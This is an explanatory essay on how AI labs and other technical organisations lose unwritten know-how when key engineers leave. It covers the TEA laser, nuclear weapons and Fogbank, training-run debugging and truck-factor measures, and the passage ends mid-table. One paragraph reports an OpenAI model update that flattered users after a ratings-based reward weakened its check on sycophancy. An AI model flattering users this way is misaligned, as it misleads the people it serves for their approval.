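# Departures of early engineers from AI labs and the loss of undocumented technical knowledge

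## Tacit knowledge and the cases that established it

Igor Babuschkin, an engineer who co-founded the AI company xAI in 2023, left in August 2025. He said he had written many of the tools the company used to launch and manage the training of its models.

The code stayed at xAI, but an engineer in his position usually knows a good deal about such tools that isn't written down, such as which warnings matter, what he tried first and dropped, and why an odd-looking setting has to stay as it is. Other AI companies have also lost early core contributors, meaning engineers and researchers who built a lab's first main systems, whether or not they were called founders. The worry about these departures is mostly about unrecorded knowledge, and it rests on an idea much older than the AI industry.

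Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave that idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognize an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers, though hardly anyone can explain how. They rely on the nose, eyes and mouth without attending to each one, because they are attending to the whole face. Polanyi added that police had found a way to draw out some of this knowledge by having witnesses choose from pictures of noses and mouths. In this example, how much people can tell depends partly on the means they have to express it.

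Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words or code. Explicit knowledge is knowledge recorded well enough for a competent stranger to use it without meeting the author. Much of the disagreement about how far a departure matters is over whether the person's tacit knowledge could have been recorded.

### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has spent most of his career watching physicists work, tried to separate these conditions in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

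Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret or assuming that the reader already knows it. Often they don't realise it matters, or nobody has the time. Given enough time and goodwill, people could make any part of it explicit, though never all of it at once.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The usual example is riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, and an engineer can build a machine that applies them, but memorising the equations will not teach a child to ride.

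Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding a bicycle through city traffic, for example, requires knowing what drivers there expect of cyclists, which varies by city and changes over time. People learn this by living among those who already know it, and Collins thinks nobody knows how to write it down. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, describes collective tacit knowledge as located in society and drawn on by individuals. Taber gives the example of craft knowledge that sometimes doesn't pass between laboratories unless staff move too.

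Programmers and AI researchers rely little on bodily skill. The open question is how much of their tacit knowledge is relational, which better record-keeping could preserve, and how much is collective.

### The TEA laser

Collins's earliest evidence came from the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. It was a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got past about half of that. It was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It also suited a sociologist, because whether the laser worked was a plain test of whether knowledge had passed from one place to another.

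In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed their members at length, and later visited the North American laboratories that the technique had come from. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long stay. Twice, people tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

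The laboratories deliberately left some information out of their papers. They were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Secrecy is only part of the explanation, though, because the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. Collins gives a clear example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Anyone who had seen a working model would build a metal frame to hold the laser's large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench. The wire up to the electrode would then be too long, with too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) for the laser to work, even though the diagram was correct.

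Laboratories could also mistake an unimportant detail for an essential one. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly by hand from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Groups usually resolved such failures with another visit or call.

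Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument unusually well because the experimental field was new and few people had learned the tricks as students. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without outside help. But he found the same problem elsewhere. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating piece of sapphire loses, and Collins (2001) attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

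### Nuclear weapons design

Nuclear weapons programs are a stronger test of whether explicit knowledge is enough than a laser on a university bench, because the governments running them had money, large staffs and in some cases another country's drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that explicit knowledge was not enough even for these governments. They concluded that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, a country that later wanted the weapons back would partly have to reinvent them.

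The book version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins its evidence with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physics was largely in place by early 1943, and some of the physicists thought the rest would be easy. The first plan, drawn up in late 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify material on the site, but much of it came from practical engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

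MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgment about which parts of a program to trust and what would work in practice. One had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic." New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They learned by working alongside senior colleagues, who criticised their proposals. One interviewee estimated that the United States then had about fifty good designers.

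Soviet scientists trying to copy the first American atomic bomb had a detailed description of it from a spy, but nobody on their team had worked on the original. They needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build it from nothing, and their leader said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain needed five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who compiled a manual from memory.

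The British result complicates the idea that knowledge simply travels with people. Each returning scientist knew his own part of the work, but there were parts none of them had worked on. The British also had less money, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Designers in both countries also had to wait for the nuclear material. MacKenzie therefore accepts that the length of these programmes is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge they lacked. He also accepts that the American designers had a motive to stress their own judgment, since many opposed a ban on weapons tests. But colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have gained from saying that the computer programs were enough.

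### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. A single organisation once made it routinely, then lost the ability to do so. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed fresh Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency had kept few records of how its plant made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left, and contractors had dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

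The agency knew this was one of the biggest risks in the programme. It considered a substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In its own review of an earlier warhead, it had warned against this assumption, "we did it before so we can do it again". In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and the agency couldn't fix them in time despite a crash effort. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready. Accounts that give $92 million count the substitute twice.

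The new Fogbank lacked an impurity, Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* reported in 2009. The original purification process had left a trace of another substance in one of the ingredients, which subtly changed the structure of the finished material in a way that a later production step relied on. Nobody in the 1980s had recorded, tested or controlled the impurity. The modern process purified the ingredient more thoroughly, which made the Fogbank worse. After tracing the fault, the new team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed and added it deliberately.

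The retired staff never knew about the impurity. The old plant's knowledge was in its working routine as much as in anyone's head. Experienced people might still have recognised the symptoms sooner. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said that retirements had made the recovery harder and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

It is less clear how much of the year's delay was due to lost knowledge. GAO mainly blamed management. The new factory opened about a year late, which matches the warhead's delay almost exactly. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, says that advocates of a new warhead cited such losses of knowledge as a reason to build it, and argues that recovering it required only making the work a priority.

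### The objection that it is only unwritten

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still doubt that they demonstrate tacit knowledge. The length of the capacitor wire fits into one sentence, and so does the impurity. If the missing piece is always a fact of that sort, the knowledge was poorly documented rather than tacit, and better notes would preserve it. The laser builders were already moving towards fuller documentation, and Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. MacKenzie concedes that skills that were once tacit can end up in manuals and machines, and that some of what Los Alamos lacked may have been ordinary explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

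The sceptic is right about many single items, which Collins classes as relational tacit knowledge. But it is hard to know which items to write down. The sentence about the wire was easy to write only after somebody had found out that the wire, out of all the unrecorded details of the apparatus, made the difference. One American laboratory that set out to follow the very detailed article first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it changed the electrode material. Recording everything is not practical either; a source MacKenzie quotes on weapons production calls full specification "an infinite task".

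Buying machines that embody the knowledge also has limits. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly before 1991 and bought much of the equipment it wanted, but a shortage of skilled people still held back its weapons programme, as did an Israeli air raid on its reactor. The designers' judgment also seems different from a missing fact. The abandoned textbook is only one man's failure, and a better writer might have got further, but he was trying to explain how to weigh one imperfect piece of evidence against another, which is much harder to write down than the length of a wire.

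When somebody resigns, an employer loses their unwritten knowledge whether or not it could have been written down, but the distinction matters a great deal for the remedy. Interviews and better documents can preserve relational knowledge, while collective knowledge survives only if enough people who share it keep working together and bring in newcomers. Even a complete loss need not be permanent. The Soviet and British teams and the Fogbank engineers all eventually succeeded, helped by knowing that success was possible. The loss mostly caused delay, along with a good deal of repeated work.

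### How a frontier lab makes a model

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions controlled by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first stage of making one is pretraining. Engineers collect and filter huge amounts of text and other data. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of this data, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. A full run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because a failed run is expensive, researchers try their ideas on small models first and have to judge which results will still hold at full size.

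Pretraining produces a system that can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, staff make it useful by training it on examples of good answers, then applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward may come from human ratings, another model's ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Researchers also evaluate what the model can do, how it fails and whether it could help someone cause serious harm. They do this throughout training and at the end, and the results determine what the team changes and whether the company releases the model.

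Software runs all of these stages. Code is explicit knowledge in a very strict sense, because a machine can execute it without help from its author. No laser builder in 1971 had instructions nearly as complete.

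## Undocumented knowledge in building a frontier model

A frontier model's code records the choices its team made but few of the reasons for them. Firms in general leave such reasons unwritten, along with their teams' conventions and rules of thumb, according to *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing know-how inside organisations.

Frontier labs publish little about how their training runs go, so most of the evidence comes from developers who release their models openly. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the fullest account. It explains how Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, trained SmolLM3. That model has 3 billion parameters, and pretraining took nearly a month on 384 chips. Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford University, wrote a similar retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model. According to *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall,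 2025), the project shares its code, data, experiments, settings and training logs. Both projects are far smaller than a frontier lab's, so they probably had fewer hardware problems. But their teams tried harder than almost anyone to write everything down, so they are a good guide to how much a team can record.

### Choosing the data

Developers decide early how much of each kind of text to use, and the resulting proportions are fully explicit. Hugging Face published a file, which anyone can copy, giving the exact share of each dataset in every phase of training.

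The file doesn't record how the team chose those shares. Scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they seem like excellent training material. One published study recommended that a quarter of the data be code. When the team tried that, scores on English tests fell significantly, so it settled on 10%. On earlier projects, it had also tried two automated methods for choosing proportions, which mostly assigned larger shares to whatever data was already plentiful. Someone who inherited only the configuration file would see 10% code and might well try 25% again, because that is still the published advice.

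The team also changes the mixture partway through a run, for instance by adding better mathematical text when maths scores stop improving. It has some principles for when to do this but no universal rule.

### Predicting from small runs

Engineers also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move after each batch. Teams choose these settings by fitting curves to the results of small runs and extrapolating.

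Much of this knowledge is now explicit. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that, before training a 129-billion-parameter model, the project announced that it expected a loss (the average prediction error) of 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower.

Even with a good forecast of the loss, engineers can't tell which of their improvements will survive at full size. In a 2025 talk about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said they were surprised by how differently parts of their work scaled, according to Deciphr AI's notes on the talk, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Hugging Face ran its main data tests for SmolLM3 at the full 3 billion parameters because tests on smaller models can lead to choosing the wrong mixture. Components also interact, and no team can test every combination, so somebody has to decide which tests are worth running, and bad choices waste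 a lot of compute. Dobson points out in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that tests and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run.

### Keeping the run going

Large training runs stop often. Meta gave an unusually detailed public account of this in 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model it trained on 992 chips. *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures, and engineers cycled out more than 100 machines. When the loss rose sharply and stayed high, they went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and lowered the learning rate. They made several other changes mid-run, and the paper refers readers to the team's logbook, which Meta also released, for the details. Few other teams have released logbooks, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that complete ones appear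 only on "rare occasions".

Two years later, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Midday heat also changed training speed by 1–2%. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful work because software now handled much of the recovery.

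Recovery from ordinary crashes has steadily come to depend less on what individual engineers know and more on tools. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that handled every failure by hand in March and April, then improved its software. A month later, a run for a larger model lost less progress to failures. By August 2026, Foreman was teaching checkpointing and automatic restarts in a course at Argonne National Laboratory (*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, 2026).

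Faults that raise no alarm are harder to leave to software. A chip can return a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a monitoring system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found 38,236 failures with a clear signal and 5,948 without one on 9,600 chips over three months. The system detected the second group from jumps in the loss and related measurements, by which time the faults were already affecting training.

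Someone has to judge whether a jump comes from a chip, the code, the data or nothing. A speaker in the GPT-4.5 talk estimated that things that looked really bad turned out fine "probably about half the time", according to annotations by Lockwood, a computing specialist.

Hugging Face describes several of these diagnoses. Hours after SmolLM3's training run began, training speed collapsed. The engineers suspected hardware and found that the shared storage system was running out of room and evicting their data. They moved the data, but the speed kept dropping. The software that fed text to the chips was also at fault, because it built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The test runs had been too short to expose the problem.

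A worse problem appeared after a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training, when SmolLM3 was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same point. Groups of chips that split the model's layers between them had all started from the same random seed, so parts of the network started out alike when they should have been different. Good records helped the engineers more than anyone's memory did. The loss curve looked normal, but they noticed the problem because they had kept scores from the predecessor's training, and they found the bug within a day because they had already tested almost everything else. They still had to restart training from the beginning.

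### A loss spike, step by step

In a healthy training run, the loss falls quickly and then slowly. A spike, or sudden jump in the loss, can come from a bad stretch of data, too high a learning rate, a faulty chip, a bug, or numbers inside the network growing too large. Many spikes pass on their own. For others, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches just before the spike, as Google did for roughly twenty spikes while training its PaLM model, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026).

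Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model on a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. The larger model's loss spiked more often, but it recovered each time. Because the project works in public, outsiders offered opinions. Some said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Based on its own experience, the team favoured carrying on.

The engineers first suspected that the weights were sometimes moving too far at once. Spikes tended to follow an unusually large gradient, the signal the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. At about step 56,400 (each step is one batch and one adjustment), the engineers lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, but the spikes continued. At about step 72,200, they began limiting the adjustment itself. On a tip from Luca Soldaini, a researcher on another open model called OLMo, they also skipped any adjustment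 far outside the normal range. These measures made the spikes milder but didn't stop them.

By step 80,000, the run had serious problems. The engineers rebuilt the stored history of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. The loss spikes stopped for a few thousand steps, then returned. They tried a different optimiser, and that run failed too. Finally, they added a component called QK-Norm to the network and kept the existing weights. Models of this type determine which earlier words matter by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. If those numbers grow too large, the comparisons become extreme and training can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales the numbers before each comparison. After the change, the loss rose once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and didn't spike again.

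An engineer who had seen this failure elsewhere would probably have tried QK-Norm much earlier. In hindsight, the failed remedies look like clues. A problem that recurs across many different batches is unlikely to come from one bad stretch of data, and if it returns after a repair to the optimiser, it probably lies in the network. A newcomer can work this out too, but an experienced engineer starts with fewer possible causes and knows what to measure first.

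Still, the OLMo team and Google DeepMind had both publicly reported that QK-Norm protects large models against spikes, and Marin's engineers had considered using it. They left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had been stable without it, a decision they now attribute to "some hubris". They lacked the judgment to see that this run needed it. That judgment is still difficult, since Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm.

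Later in the same project, near step 190,000, the training loss jumped again and stayed up, but the loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on, didn't change. An unstable network would normally raise both losses, so the engineers suspected the data, and found that a simple shuffling method had put similar documents close together. Hugging Face had a related problem when SmolLM3's loss curve turned noisy after a software change. The pattern "rang a bell" because the team had found a shuffling bug in its own code a few years before. The team checked the shuffling, confirmed the fault, and reshuffled the data in about an hour. Someone who didn't remember the earlier bug would have had little reason to check the shuffling first.

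Experience can also mislead. Marin skipped a component it needed because its earlier runs had been stable. OpenAI staff working on GPT-4.5 voted on the likely cause of several puzzling faults, and the true cause "got the least votes", according to one of them, quoted by Deciphr AI. It was an error in a basic addition function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, in code that most users never run. An engineer found it by reading through the code, and fixing it resolved several symptoms that had looked unrelated.

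Marin's abandoned attempts to fix the spikes used about 0.02 trillion tokens, compared with 6.4 trillion for the finished model. The shuffling fault and a separate data error took more computing to fix because the team chose to repeat the whole last phase of training, about a sixth of the total.

### Choosing rewards and trusting results

Some post-training rewards are easy to write down, such as automatic checks on code. Others only approximate what the staff want, and someone has to judge how far to trust them. Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), an interview with the OpenAI researcher Josh McGrath, describes data quality and trust in the reward signal, rather than the optimisation method, as the real innovation.

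OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) relays the company's explanation. OpenAI trains each update with a mix of reward signals, and this one included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the main one that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they had no score to support this, and OpenAI released it. The testers turned out to be right, but one case can't show how often such hunches are, because nobody publishes reports about the wrong ones.

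Test scores also need interpretation. Marin found that an early version of its model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the questions were phrased differently, the score looked much more reasonable. Test questions had leaked into the training data in a different format from the standard test, and this made the model do worse on the standard format, although a leak would normally raise a score. The engineers had already corrected the code that let the questions in, but an old copy of the data was still on the cluster. Anyone who took the score at face value would have blamed the model's maths, which was also poor on a test with no known leak.

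Hugging Face discovered by chatting with a half-trained model that its software had deleted every system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model) from the post-training data. The model's test scores hadn't revealed this. Lockwood notes that OpenAI's staff said in the GPT-4.5 talk that one of their best tests was how well a model predicts the company's own unpublished code, because the model can't have memorised it. A lab can easily list the tests it trusts, but keeping the list current and recording what made someone doubt a particular result are harder.

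### Four things that leave with a person

The training recipe, which includes the data mixture, the settings and the order of the training phases, is the easiest knowledge to recover. A successor could rebuild nearly all of it from code and logs if the lab keeps both. Changes that someone made by hand during a run need more care, because the settings don't show why they were made. For example, Marin's engineers accidentally turned off a safeguard for several thousand steps, and someone reading only the settings could think they did it on purpose.

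The record of failed experiments is harder to use, even when the logs survive. When Marin swapped optimisers, the log would show that the new one failed, but the engineers thought it probably needed more tuning. A successor who saw only the log might rule it out for good. Published papers don't fill this gap. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3, says in a lecture summary that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper" (*The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*). Successors can rerun the experiments, but they have to pay for them again.

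Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments and ideas are worth trying before the results are in. Code and logs record little of it, because they show what someone chose and how it turned out, but not the ideas the person dismissed without a test. A successor could learn something from studying old decisions, but Hugging Face thinks people mostly learn model training by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. If that's right, a lab replaces lost taste mainly by giving other people enough training runs to practise on.

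Departing engineers also take with them their knowledge of who knows what. *Hivemind* notes that employees often don't know which colleagues could use what they know. A code repository shows who wrote a file, but not who is worth asking about a strange loss curve. Some of the useful people are outside the company, like the OLMo researcher who helped Marin. When the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, another AI company, spent several months helping with the infrastructure, as he and Cursor's research lead discussed on a Sequoia Capital podcast. A successor can relearn who knows what inside the company by asking around, but contacts at other companies are more personal and may leave with whoever made them.

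### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals usually match a leading lab within months, which suggests that not all of this knowledge is both scarce and decisive. Epoch AI, an AI research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (models anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The lag has also shortened. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4o in December 2024, after about seven months.

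The recent trend is less clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the four-month gap was slightly wider than in October 2025. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

Computing power may matter more than know-how. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a broad knowledge test. It separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across companies, lasting differences between companies, and factors particular to each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Companies differed in efficiency, especially on smaller models, where some got up to 61 times as much from the same compute as others. But two models from the same company could also differ by a factor of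 more than 40, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company has one superior recipe.

This is good evidence that a lab can't stay ahead on know-how alone. It is weaker evidence that know-how is unimportant, because the study covers only models that companies finished and released, not runs that failed. The top model's compute grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, and the skill needed to keep such large runs working is counted in the regression as part of the effect of compute. The data also end in March 2025, so they miss more recent changes in how labs train models.

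Rivals can catch up after a short lag without rediscovering everything themselves. Some learn from published work. Hugging Face's earlier guide to training on many chips, which anyone can download for free, drew on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the ability without the methods behind it. Other rivals hire people who already have the knowledge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that high staff turnover spreads AI knowledge quickly between companies and countries, and notes that trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general skill and experience. To the extent that rivals catch up by hiring, their speed shows that the knowledge travels with people, which is what a lab worries about when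 someone leaves.

The knowledge that spreads is also mostly about the previous generation of models. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough compute. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, it found training another GPT-4 much easier, but GPT-4.5 still took hundreds of people and nearly all of the company's effort. The unwritten part of the knowledge is probably largest in work a lab is attempting for the first time.

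The lag between companies is therefore only a rough guide to how much one departure delays a lab. A lab that loses an engineer still has the code, the logs and the engineer's colleagues, which a rival lacks. It should normally recover faster than a rival could catch up, provided that some of those colleagues understand the parts of the system the engineer worked on.

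## How few people hold the knowledge

Knowledge is concentrated inside a company when few of an engineer's colleagues understand the same parts of the system. Discussions of AI talent often confuse this with the small number of countries and companies that can train a leading model. When an engineer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the United States loses nobody and the knowledge stays within the same small group of companies, but OpenAI may have lost the only person who knew why part of its training code works the way it does.

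### Countries and companies

The United States and China produce most of the notable AI models. In 2025 the United States released 50, China 31 and third-placed South Korea five, according to *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. Fudan University's summary of the same survey puts the world total at 95. The best American and Chinese models are also close in ability. The American lead was 2.7% in March 2026, according to *Inside the AI Index* (2026) by Stanford HAI, the institute that runs the survey.

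The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Switzerland and Singapore have the most researchers per capita, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

China also trains much of its own talent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. Their June 2026 update, published through Stanford's Hoover Institution, added two newer papers, for a total of 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. American know-how is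 evidently not essential for staffing a lab close to the frontier, although the 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group.

OpenAI released 19 of the world's 95 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, according to Data Party THU. Together, these four companies released just over half the total. Model counts are a crude guide to know-how, though, because they depend partly on how often a company chooses to release a model. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, so much of the explicit knowledge stays inside the companies too.

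People carry some of this knowledge from one company to another. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The industry therefore keeps most of what these people know. It also employs thousands of people in such jobs, but probably far fewer understand any particular system.

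### The truck factor

Software developers have worried for decades about relying on too few people. In 1994 someone posted a made-up report to the mailing list for Python, then a little-known programming language, announcing the death of its creator, Guido van Rossum. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on one man.

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project with nobody who knows it well. The name comes from asking how many would have to be hit by a truck, but the measure also applies to resignations. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to estimate it from a project's change history, which version-control software keeps automatically.

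They begin by scoring how well each developer is likely to know each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else has made. Creating a file raises the score about as much as making seven later changes to it. Other people's changes lower the score, each by less than the one before because of the logarithm (ln). The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

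A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and is more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it 20 times, while Ben has changed it 12 times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 3.280 − 0.823, or about 6.85. Ben's is 3.293 + 1.968 − 0.977, or about 4.28, which is 63% of Ana's, so the file has one author. If Ben had made 17 changes, his score would have been more than 75% of Ana's and the file would have had two authors.

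Avelino and colleagues then remove the person who is an author of the most files, and repeat this until fewer than half the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

Take an invented lab with six engineers and five components, and treat each component as a single file.

| Component | Authors |
|---|---|
| Run launcher | Ana |
| Data pipeline | Ana |
| Optimiser | Ana, Ben |
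| Reward code | Ben |
| Evaluation suite | Chen, Dina, Emil, Farah |

Ana leaves first because she is an author of three components, more than anyone else. The launcher and the data pipeline then have no author, but the other three components (60%) still do. Ben leaves next because he is an author of two components, the most of anyone left. Only the evaluation suite (20%) then has an author, so the truck factor is two.

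Four of the six engineers know only the evaluation suite, so all four could resign and the lab would still have an author for each of the other four components. Ana's departure would be much more serious. If every training run depends on the launcher, losing her alone could halt training, even though the truck factor is two. If Farah learned the launcher and the data pipeline well enough to count as an author of both, the truck factor would rise only to three, but the reward code would be the only component that still depended on one person. The table is therefore more useful than the truck factor for deciding whom to train.

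### What the truck factor shows in real projects

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these, 45 (34%) had a truck factor of one and 42 (31%) had a truck factor of two. Linux, the operating system, had the highest, at 57. In the median project, only 23% of developers were an author of at least one file. Backbone, a widely used tool for building websites, had 248 developers, of whom six were authors.

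The results depend heavily on which files researchers count. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation recipes and two when they left them out. Most of the recipes had little to do with how the program itself worked.

The researchers also asked the developers whether the estimates were right, and got usable answers from 62 projects. Developers in 49 of them agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers. Developers in only 30 agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. In 27 they disagreed, usually because they thought somebody else could take over.

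Three of the projects had already experienced such a loss. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on a phone, almost stopped after its single main author's employer abandoned it. At Metrics, a tool for monitoring software, some problems went unresolved for a long time before another developer offered to take over. Homebrew Cask, an extension of Homebrew, continued without trouble, which one of its developers credited to thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. Documentation was also by far the most common answer when the researchers asked what would reduce the effects of losing main developers.

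A truck factor is therefore a reasonable count of who knows the code now, but it doesn't measure how long anyone else would need to learn it. It can also count people who no longer know the code. A developer of the programming language Clojure pointed out that when code is old enough, even its original author has to start again with "essentially fresh eyes".

### Knowledge at risk from turnover

The truck factor describes something close to a worst case, in which the people who know the most all leave. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues instead measured what projects lose in practice, with methods banks use to estimate how much money they could lose in a bad period.

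The researchers assumed that the last developer to change a line of code is the one who understands it. They classed a file as abandoned once people who had left accounted for at least 90% of its lines, and counted how many files became abandoned each quarter. From these counts they estimated the knowledge at risk, a level of loss that a project should reach or exceed in only about one quarter in twenty. They also estimated the expected shortfall, the average loss in those quarters.

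They studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and a commercial product at the telecommunications company Avaya. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard later repeated the work on Chromium and seven other open-source projects. The figures below give the number of files abandoned per quarter.

| Project | Median | Mean | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall |
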